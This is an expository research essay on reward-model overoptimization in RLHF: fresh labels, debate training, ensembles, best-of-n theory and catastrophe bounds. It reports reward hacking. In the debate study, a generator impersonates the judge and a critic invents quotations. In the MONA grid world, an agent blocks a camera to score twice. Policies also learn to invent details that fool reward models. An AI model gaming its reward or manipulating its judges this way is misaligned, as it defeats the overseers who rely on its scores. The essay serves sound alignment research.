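Developers usually collect all their labels before reinforcement learning begins, on responses from the starting policy. By the time gold reward peaks, the policy is writing responses unlike any that overseers have compared. A developer can also collect labels during training, on the policy's current responses. These labels may be no more accurate than the first batch, but they cover the kind of responses that the next training steps will reward.

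### Why perfect labels can still mislead

Suppose summaries improve with length up to about 48 tokens and get worse beyond that, and a simple reward model can only score them with a straight line in length. The starting policy writes summaries of 20 to 40 tokens. A perfect overseer compares a million pairs of them, and the best-fitting line slopes upward. The policy then learns to write 60-token summaries, and the line still rewards every extra token. Another million labels on the starting policy's summaries would not change the line, but a few labels on summaries of 50 to 70 tokens would reveal the mistake.

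Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of this. As the number of labels grows, the reward model approaches the best possible fit on the starting policy's responses, but training needs the best fit on the current policy's responses. If the reward model cannot match the overseer's standard exactly, these two fits generally differ as soon as the policy changes, and no number of labels on the old responses closes the gap. The gap is entirely learning error, and it fits the finding that larger reward models, which can match a complicated standard more closely, have a lower β.

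Their remedy is to periodically retrain the reward model on the old labels, weighting each labeled pair by the current policy's probability of writing both responses divided by the starting policy's. This gives more weight to pairs that resemble what the policy writes now. They tested this on the Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying both the labels and the gold reward. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the share of summaries that the gold model rated above the reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6%.

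The reweighting may account for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model but measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one gave 67.5%. The researchers also flattened the weights heavily, raising each to the power 0.001, because extreme weights make the fit unstable. At that power, a pair that has become a trillion times more likely counts only about 3% more.

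Reweighting also cannot add information about responses that nobody labeled. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes another way to avoid new labels, in which the reward model keeps learning from the current policy's responses through a self-supervised objective. No overseer sees the new responses in this method or in Ackermann and colleagues' method, so neither method can correct a mistake in the original labels.

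### What k rounds of fresh labels should add

Gao and colleagues worked out how much fresh labels should help if their reinforcement learning formula holds in every round. In one round, a policy that travels a distance d gains d(α − β log d). Now divide the same distance into k rounds of length d/k, and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each round. One round then gains

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

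Adding up k such rounds cancels the 1/k in front, and log(d/k) is log d − log k, so the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh labels therefore add β·d·log k to the gold reward at distance d. The new curve peaks at d* = k·exp(α/β − 1), which is k times the old distance. The peak height is still β·d*, so it also grows by a factor of k, and the KL divergence at the peak grows by a factor of k². The table continues the earlier invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.5. Its last column assumes that gold rewards follow a normal distribution.

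| Rounds | Distance at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Height of the peak | Starting policy's responses at least this good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 nats | 1.4 | 1 in 12 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 30 nats | 2.7 | 1 in 300 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 118 nats | 5.4 | 1 in 40 million |

The last row is hard to believe, and the derivation rests on assumptions that Gao and colleagues state. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy. They also assume that distances add up. Their evidence for this is that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

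The formula must also fail when k is large, because β·d·log k grows without limit while d stays fixed. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down below some minimum distance per round but do not estimate that minimum. Aouad and colleagues' limit on the gain at a given distance, √2·σ·d, allows a rough estimate. In the example, the formula exceeds that limit once a round covers a distance of less than about 0.44, or 0.19 nats. For a run with a total distance of 2.7, the formula therefore predicts an impossible gain if there are more than six rounds.

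Fresh labels help only through β. Random error in the scores lowers α, and fresh labels do not reverse this. The derivation also assumes that the labels are correct. If an overseer always prefers the more polished answer, each new round of labels will repeat that bias, and the policy will keep moving toward more polished answers.

### Four rounds in practice

Gao and colleagues left these assumptions for others to test. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the labels and the gold reward, so the results again concern learning error. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated nearly every setting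 with eight random seeds.

Collecting new labels in each round helped. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distances when each round restarted from the original policy. This was true even when the reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so part of the benefit came from which responses were labeled, not the number of labels. Training on all the labels so far worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This could be because there were four times as many labels, or because a policy that restarts from the beginning produces responses similar to both the old and the new ones as it trains.

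The gains shrank with each round and mostly stopped after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the fourth round should have raised the peak by as much as the second.

The comparison of starting points bears more directly on the assumption that distances add up across rounds. In Gao and colleagues' derivation, each round continues from the policy that the previous round produced. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of outputs to learn from. The best results came from restarting from the original policy each round and training it against the improved reward model, in which case the distances do not add up. Later rounds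 do better because the reward model has improved, but the formula rules out such improvement by keeping its coefficients constant.

Wolf and colleagues ran each round for its full 6,000 steps, so the second round began from a policy already past its peak. This is not quite a fair test of the formula, whose k-fold gain requires each round to stop at its own peak. A developer who sees only the proxy reward cannot locate that peak. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result gave steady improvement, particularly with the larger reward model, but still did worse than full restarts in the fourth round.

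### Updating after every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) shortened each round to a single batch of 64 prompts, updating both the policy and the reward model being trained after each one. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, simulated the human labelers. It chose between responses at random, with probabilities set by its scores, so the labels contained random errors but no systematic ones when judged against the gold standard.

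Updating this often did not prevent collapse. The team found that earlier online methods improve for a while and then "tank", even with fresh labels. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance. The policy's training signal for each pair of responses is normally the reward model's probability that one response wins, minus one half. The team stopped the collapse by adding a small positive constant to this signal. So a fall in gold reward during online training doesn't necessarily mean the labels are stale or inaccurate.

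They also changed which pairs the simulated labeler sees. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every possible pair. The labeler then judged the pair on which the predictions varied most. For example, one prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The method could have chosen "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but a label on that pair would have taught the reward model almost nothing. It chose "positive" and "Neutral".

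With this selection, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of 200,000 labels collected in advance. Online training with random pairs also did much better than collecting labels in advance, though the gain was smaller. The comparison somewhat favors collecting in advance, because the researchers kept that method's best checkpoint according to the simulated labelers, which a developer without a gold reward could not do. Their claim that a million labels would match a billion collected in advance is an extrapolation of the fitted curves.

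Aouad and colleagues' ceiling for a given number of labels does not allow for gains from collecting labels during training, because their model assumes that the reward of one response carries no information about the reward of any other. No part of the pool is therefore a better place to search than another. Real responses resemble each other, and an improved policy produces more of the close comparisons that a reward model still gets wrong.

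The value of a careful oversight label therefore depends on which answers it compares. Judging two nearly identical answers may be wasted effort, while judging a pair on which the reward model's predictions disagree can change what the policy learns next. Asghari and colleagues suggest extending their method with AI-assisted feedback, including debate, but did not test this.

### A critic that trains with the policy

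A judge that scores responses directly covers everything the policy writes, but it stays fixed while the policy learns which mistakes the judge misses. Debate training lets part of the overseer change too. Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

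The generator writes a solution, and the critic argues against it in a short message, for which the researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the criticism, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic receives the remaining share. One policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both generator and critic and learns from both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. After training, developers use only the generator's first answer, so the critic's only purpose is to improve the reward during training.

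The baseline used the same policy and judge without a critic. A third setup rewarded the generator for matching the reference answer and served as an approximate upper limit. The gold reward also came from reference answers, on held-out problems. The judge scores directly, so the results concern label error.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
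| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell while the judge's reward kept rising |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stayed level |
| Reference answers | 77.3% | Stayed level |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. The figure is imprecise because it rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and a single run with reference answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they note this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

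The judge's errors explain the difference in the decline. The team measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference answers, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and this impersonation did not appear, though the generator still took mathematical shortcuts.

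Debate also peaked later, but this is weak evidence that it delays overoptimization. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles in balance, and only half of each batch trained the generator. A policy that learns more slowly will take longer to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so slower learning could also explain part of the long plateau. The paper reports training steps but not KL divergence, so we don't know how far the policy had moved from its starting point when it peaked.

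A second experiment is less exposed to this objection. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline then collapsed sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With both, the weakened judge nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critic alone. Its verdicts were worse from the start but declined at about the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggested that the rate may matter more than the starting level. If so, a judge's accuracy before training does not fully predict how long its verdicts will remain useful.

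The critic apparently has to learn alongside the generator, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. However, Kenton and colleagues also cite best-of-n experiments in which adding a critic's turn improved accuracy but optimizing the critic helped little further. Best-of-n only selects from what a model already writes, so it may miss what a critic learns over thousands of steps, though the disagreement is unresolved.

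### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its messages grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Even with these limits, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems and to write in bold capitals, and it invented quotations when trained against the weakened judge. The default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

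Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project that also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge and found that accuracy rose while exploitation of the judge got worse. The critic in that project won with spurious objections, which lead a judge to reject correct solutions. That may explain why the generator kept improving, since wrongful rejections tend to do less harm than wrongful approvals. The concurrent project also used easier problems, most of which its starting policy could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team limited the policy's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens.

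Earlier work mostly did not measure overoptimization. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading questions and tested whether the judge then picked the right answer more often. They first retrained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts because the original sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time. A more accurate judge is a better overseer, but the experiment did not train a policy to write better answers, so it could not show when answer quality peaks during training.

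Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate without training helps only when the critic classifies solutions more accurately than the judge does alone. The judge's general ability did not predict where debate would help.

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to classify solutions using the reference answers, and it learned this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge often did not change its verdict even when the critic could recognize that a solution was wrong.

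The team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* presents the hypothesis that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. On this view, a better fixed judge delays overoptimization but cannot prevent it. The experiments support this only for the judges tested. Mathematics is also a favorable case for debate because a critic can point to a definite mistake. On questions of taste or judgment, a persuasive wrong argument may be much harder to expose.

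### Reward models trained on a better overseer's labels

Fresh labels improve a fitted reward model, and debate improves a judge that scores directly, but none of these debate experiments fits a separate reward model to labels from debates, critiques or assisted judges and then measures where gold reward peaks. The closest work that Kenton and colleagues discuss is by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), who trained a weak supervisor on material from stronger debaters to study how well a strong model learns from a weak one.

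*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a small study that replaces an ideal overseer with a learned one. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains an agent to look only a step or a few steps ahead, while an overseer who considers long-term consequences approves or disapproves of each action. The study used a grid world in which an agent earns points for putting a ball into a box but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice.

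In the original MONA results, the policy cheated in 91.5% of episodes when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When trained with exact approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath replaced exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

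Heath also tried noisy and deliberately flawed approval, but strong cheating did not return under any learned overseer, so the study found no relationship between cheating and how bad the overseer was. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that has barely learned the task has probably not learned to cheat at it either.

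## Does the reward model limit what better labels can bring?

Debate, critics and careful labelers all aim to reduce label error. In most training, however, a fitted reward model stands between the overseer and the policy, and Gao and colleagues' policies eventually got worse even though every label was correct. If learning error alone can produce a peak, perfect labels would leave that peak in place, and no overseer can do better than perfect labels. Step by step, the argument is:

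1. The policy trains against the scores of a reward model, not against the overseer's own judgments.
2. The reward model makes errors on responses unlike those in its training data.
3. Optimization moves the policy toward responses that those errors favor.
4. Gold reward therefore peaks at some distance from the starting policy, even if every label is correct.
5. Better labels can therefore raise the peak no higher than it would be with perfect labels.

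Developers can avoid training against a fitted reward model, but doing so has drawbacks. The claims about the reward model's errors are well supported. The conclusion needs rewording because gold reward sometimes levels off without falling, and because an overseer can also choose which responses to label.

### Training without a fitted reward model

When a judge scores every response directly, no reward model introduces learning error, and any improvement in the judge reaches the policy at once. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger verifier improved the policy in this way. The argument that the reward model limits the benefit of better labels does not apply to such training.

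The overseer then has to judge everything the policy writes. People can't do this, but a model can. More elaborate oversight takes more compute. In the debate experiments, every solution needed a critic's message and eight votes from the judge. A judge model is also a trained network that can fail on unfamiliar responses. Wang, Tian and colleagues conclude in their survey of reward hacking that a judge with stronger reasoning is not necessarily harder to exploit.

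A middle course is for the overseer to check a sample of responses during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* with policies of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. They checked responses at random. A checked response received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward by more than a set tolerance. They kept the expected fine constant, so rarer checks carried heavier fines. Checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate, as scored by separate judge models, by about 4 points. Rare checks with heavy fines did little better than no checks.

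Their main runs produced about 307,000 responses, so checking 20% of them would mean about 61,000 checks, nearly as many as the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit dataset. The checks came from the gold standard itself, so they had none of the label errors a real overseer would make.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

A reward model that predicts good labels accurately may still have many errors left to exploit. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far the labels determine what a reward model learns. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human labels, which gave 25 reward models per size.

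On held-out Reddit comparisons, the 25 largest reward models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. All 25 had learned from the same labels, so this disagreement is learning error. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, and larger models still gave their own top choices much higher scores than models from other pretraining runs gave them.

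Equally accurate reward models can produce very different policies. Wang, Du and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama reward models on comparisons from one pool, where the gold standard, an average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, had chosen the winner of each pair. They gave the stronger Qwen model less data so that both models predicted held-out labels with 79.8% accuracy. After reinforcement learning, they asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

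| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | None (before training) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model scored confident, invented details above honest uncertainty, and its policies made things up almost every time. The Llama reward model gave high scores to responses that appeared diligent, and its policies typically explained how to look up an answer without giving one. The Llama policy trained against that reward model answered 2% of the factual questions correctly, down from 35%. The difference in data may have contributed to the contrast, but both sets of labels met the same standard, so a worse overseer doesn't explain either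 behavior.

Errors like these may be rare among the responses that the overseer labeled. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on how much they can matter once the policy has moved. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of responses it trained on, measured against what people want. The gap between the policy's average proxy reward and its average gold reward is then at most

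C · √L.

The coverage factor C measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data. C² is the average, over the responses the policy now writes, of each response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the training data. C is 1 if the two probabilities are still equal for every response.

Suppose a reward model is right on 99% of its training responses and overrates the other 1% by a full point. L is 0.01, so √L is 0.1. If training raises the share of overrated responses to 50%, C is about 5 and the bound is 0.5. The true gap is also 0.5, since half of the responses are overrated by a point. The policy reaches this gap at a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats.

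Better labels and larger reward models can lower L, but C multiplies the remaining error. For best-of-n, if the reward model was trained on the policy's own responses, C is about √(n/2), which is 5.7 for 64 samples and 23 for 1,024. Each time the developer quadruples n, the reward model's typical error has to halve for the bound to stay the same. The bound gives the worst case, so it does not show that a policy will move toward the errors.

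### When optimization finds the errors

A reward model's error matters only if it changes which responses score highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n never makes them worse. In the experiments on flawed verifiers, policies also failed to find some of the errors that researchers had planted.

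*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows what determines whether best-of-n and similar methods raise gold reward. Each response the starting policy might write has a position u in the ranking by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n picks position u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Raising n slightly moves probability to positions above e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 10% of responses when n is 10 and the top 1% when n is 100. Gold reward rises as long as the responses gaining probability are better than those losing it. As n grows, the result depends on a smaller group of responses at the top of the ranking.

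Suppose the gold reward of a response equals its position u, except in the top 1%, where the reward model has been fooled and the gold reward is zero. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

It starts at 0.49 for a single sample, peaks at 0.81 with about 10 samples, and falls to 0.36 with 100. This reward model would rank about 98% of random pairs correctly. If better training cut the bad group to 0.1% of responses, the peak would rise to 0.94 and move to about 31 samples, so a tenfold reduction in the error lets the developer use about three times as many samples.

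Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the curve: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. They state that no other shape can occur for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. The result holds if gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Suppose instead that gold reward is 1 for responses in the top 10% by proxy score, except those between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward from best-of-n then rises to 0.73 at about 25 samples, falls to 0.30 at 250 and rises to 0.95 at 3,000. So an imperfect reward model does not have to produce a single peak, or any peak.

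Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors, described earlier, gives one possible reason why the highest-scoring responses would be bad, and its proof shows why a KL penalty would not help. If the policy produces responses with errors above a high threshold t a fraction c/t of the time, those responses alone raise the average proxy reward by at least c. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the starting policy's probability of producing such an error.

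If P shrinks exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm is t and the required KL divergence is about c however large t is. A ten-point gain (c = 10) therefore takes about 10 nats. If P shrinks only as 1/t³, the same gain takes about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap on KL divergence could even make matters worse, since the policy could raise its score by making rare errors more extreme and letting quality slip elsewhere. Putting an upper limit on the reward prevents this.

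Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in public reward models and suspect that errors depend on the quality of the response. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails, which would explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause a fall. In an example from their paper, gold reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for ordinary responses, with gold rewards between −1 and 1, contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Responses with a proxy score above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74. For those above 4, the average is only 0.32, because lucky ordinary responses outnumber truly excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the eventual average at zero, but it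 recovers slowly toward 1 as the cutoff rises further.)

### Stopping, penalties and ensembles

Gold reward does not always fall by much. In runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, it mostly rose and then leveled off, never dropping more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Proxy reward kept rising, and by the end, 41% to 66% of its gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. Gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak in a run with a weaker penalty, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger ones.

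The fourth step of the argument should therefore be that gold reward peaks or levels off. Either one is enough to establish the limit, because more optimization then brings no gain.

Gao and colleagues studied the penalty more directly, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which has the same effect as stopping early. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at each distance with no measurable gain in gold reward, so the proxy reward became more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also could not explain why another penalty, which their reinforcement learning algorithm uses to limit how far each update moves the policy, seemed to cause less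 overoptimization.

Stopping at the peak avoids the fall in gold reward but doesn't raise the peak. With best-of-n, the developer still gains at most α²/(4β) and has to find where to stop. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores to compute the number of samples that maximizes gold reward. It can also tune a softer selection rule, which picks among n responses at random but favors high scores. A careful overseer too expensive to label a whole training set could still judge enough responses to locate the peak. The reward model's errors would not distort these judgments, which are used directly to choose n.

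Ensembles of reward models act on the errors directly. Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles greatly reduced overoptimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues got a less encouraging result with human labels. Ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, as Coste's did, helped less than ensembles built from five separate pretraining runs. The comparison used Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model, trained on the same labels, as the gold standard. With best-of-n, a single reward model improved on the starting policy for 85.3% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, gold reward fell most often with single models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it fell only when the smallest reward models supplied the scores.

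The ensembles did not prevent several bad habits, because all their members made the same mistake:

- In chat, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half. Only about 8% of the answers in the labeled data were lists, and they were as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long and copied more of the post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which makes a false statement less likely.

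The members of a reward model ensemble disagree about responses near the training data, and averaging their scores or penalizing their disagreement helps. Far from the data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, leaving no disagreement to detect. The ensemble favored lists although the labels had not, so this preference was a learning error, and an overseer who judged the same pairs perfectly would not have prevented it.

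The choice of gold standard also affected how much overoptimization the team saw. Reinforcement learning showed more decline when they replaced the larger reward model with PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on these labels. A gold model trained on the same labels as the reward model it checks shares some of that model's mistakes, so it fails to catch them.

Ensembles need not take much compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three output layers to one reward model and used the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well as three separate reward models. The separate models had all started from the same pretrained network, so the test does not show that the three-output model would match a more varied ensemble.

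### What perfect labels would be worth

How tightly the reward model limits the gain depends on how much of the decline comes from learning error. In the best-of-n formula, β measures how quickly gains wear off with distance. Suppose it is the sum of two parts:

β = β(label) + β(learning).

Perfect labels would remove the part of β caused by label error and leave β(learning), the part caused by learning error. The peak's height is α²/(4β), so perfect labels would multiply it by β/β(learning). If learning error causes 80% of the decline, better labels can raise the peak by at most 25%.

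The table shows two invented cases. Both have α = 1 and a total β of 0.25, so they start with the same curve, which peaks at a height of 1 when the distance is 2.

| | Mostly label error | Mostly learning error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label part of β | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Learning part of β | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Peak at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Peak with half the label part removed | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Peak with perfect labels | 2.5 | 1.25 |
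| Peak with the same labels and half the learning part removed | 1.25 | 1.67 |

A developer who sees only the starting curve cannot tell which column applies. In the first column, improving oversight is the better choice. In the second, halving the reward model's learning error raises the peak more than perfect oversight would.

Nobody has measured whether the two parts add up in this way, and the limit could be looser or tighter than the table suggests. Label mistakes seem to create learning error, as when Coste and colleagues' reward models fitted individual flipped labels. Cleaner labels would then reduce both parts, and the limit would be looser. But a better overseer may also apply a more complicated standard, such as marking down a proof for a subtle flaw. A reward model that could imitate a crude standard might not manage the more complicated one, and its learning error would grow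 as the label error shrank.

The table also keeps α fixed. Noise in the scores lowers α, so better labels might raise it, and the height of the peak depends on α². If perfect labels also raised α to 1.2, the peak in the second column would be 1.8 instead of 1.25.

In the first column, the new peak would also be out of reach. It is at a distance of 5, or 25 nats, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach it. With 60,000 samples, gold reward would be 2.16, about twice the peak with the starting reward model. A developer with a practical limit on n would find that drawing more samples kept helping, and would not see a peak.

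Some of the missing measurements would be straightforward to make. The overseer who supplied the labels can judge responses from optimized policies, and any decline by that overseer's standard is learning error. Stiennon and colleagues did this by asking labelers from the same pool to judge their overoptimized summaries. A more reliable judge of the same responses would show how much further decline the label errors had caused. Fitting β to both curves at several levels of label quality would test whether the contributions of learning error and label error add up.

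The limit also rises as reward models grow, because their learning error shrinks. Better oversight that helps little with today's reward model may help more with a larger one, because label error makes up a larger share of the remaining error. Adding labels raises the limit more slowly. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, and it holds however the developer fits the reward model.

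Besides correcting labels on the same pairs, an overseer can label the policy's newer responses, which also reduced learning error in the experiments with repeated labeling. Asking the overseer to explain its verdicts may help too. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges avoided the visible decline only when they had trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The last step of the argument is therefore justified only for a fixed reward model and a fixed set of labeled responses, where correcting the labels can raise the peak only as high as learning error allows.

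### Much more capable policies

The experiments above involve policies that write short texts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that is very good at bringing about whatever outcome scores highest. In their model, a designer's true reward assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

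They compare two ways of knowing nothing. An agent that acts without any information about its environment, such as an untrained robot that falls over, achieves little and does little harm. An agent that skillfully maximizes an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world into something worthless. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the values of these two. Their theorem is that an agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy reward contains at least

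(1/p) · D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest on average. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads about as often as maximizing an arbitrary reward succeeds.

D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, which Marklund and colleagues say can be very large. That number is multiplied by 1/p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. A capable agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches the first outcome it can achieve, which is on average about 1/p places down, so the top of the ranking has to be mostly safe.

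Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and maximizing an arbitrary reward succeeds about 1% of the time. D is then about 2.3 bits, far less than in the cases Marklund and colleagues have in mind. If even the easiest outcome is achievable only one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison label gives at most one bit, so a perfect overseer would have to supply at least 2.3 million labels. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, each gives at most 0.19 bits and the minimum rises to about 12 million. Perfect oversight would therefore cut the minimum by a factor of about five, which helps but is small compared with what an extremely low p adds.

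For a real system, the size of the requirement depends largely on p. A language model can almost always write a good summary of a Reddit post, so p is close to 1 and the requirement is not much more than D. Marklund and colleagues consider agents in complicated environments, such as a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid, where an outcome is a long record of everything that happens and any particular record is extremely unlikely. They suggest that describing one record might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of records.

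Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, so a great many labels are needed. A second theorem groups outcomes that share the same value, so that one label covers a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would hardly change, because outcomes in a group would tend to be possible or impossible together. This is the weakest point in the argument, because if a group is as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody has tampered with the safety tests", a capable agent can probably bring about some member of it in almost any circumstances, and the requirement shrinks. How much can be learned about distant cases from a few labels also determines the size of β, so the theorem leaves the central question about learning error open.

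They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy reward and some limited amount of optimization will do better than acting without information, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. They limit optimization with a penalty on the KL divergence from a starting policy, as in ordinary RLHF. The result doesn't establish how large the gain is or how to find the right amount of optimization. It does reproduce, from very general assumptions, the familiar curve in which a little optimization against an imperfect reward helps and unlimited optimization by a sufficiently capable agent leads to disaster.

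Between these two extremes, the shape of the curve may change as policies become more capable. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail, possibly abruptly, for policies able to manipulate the reward model. A value of β measured with a weaker policy would then be too optimistic. Even perfect labels on ordinary responses would not help much, because those responses would contain no examples of the manipulation.

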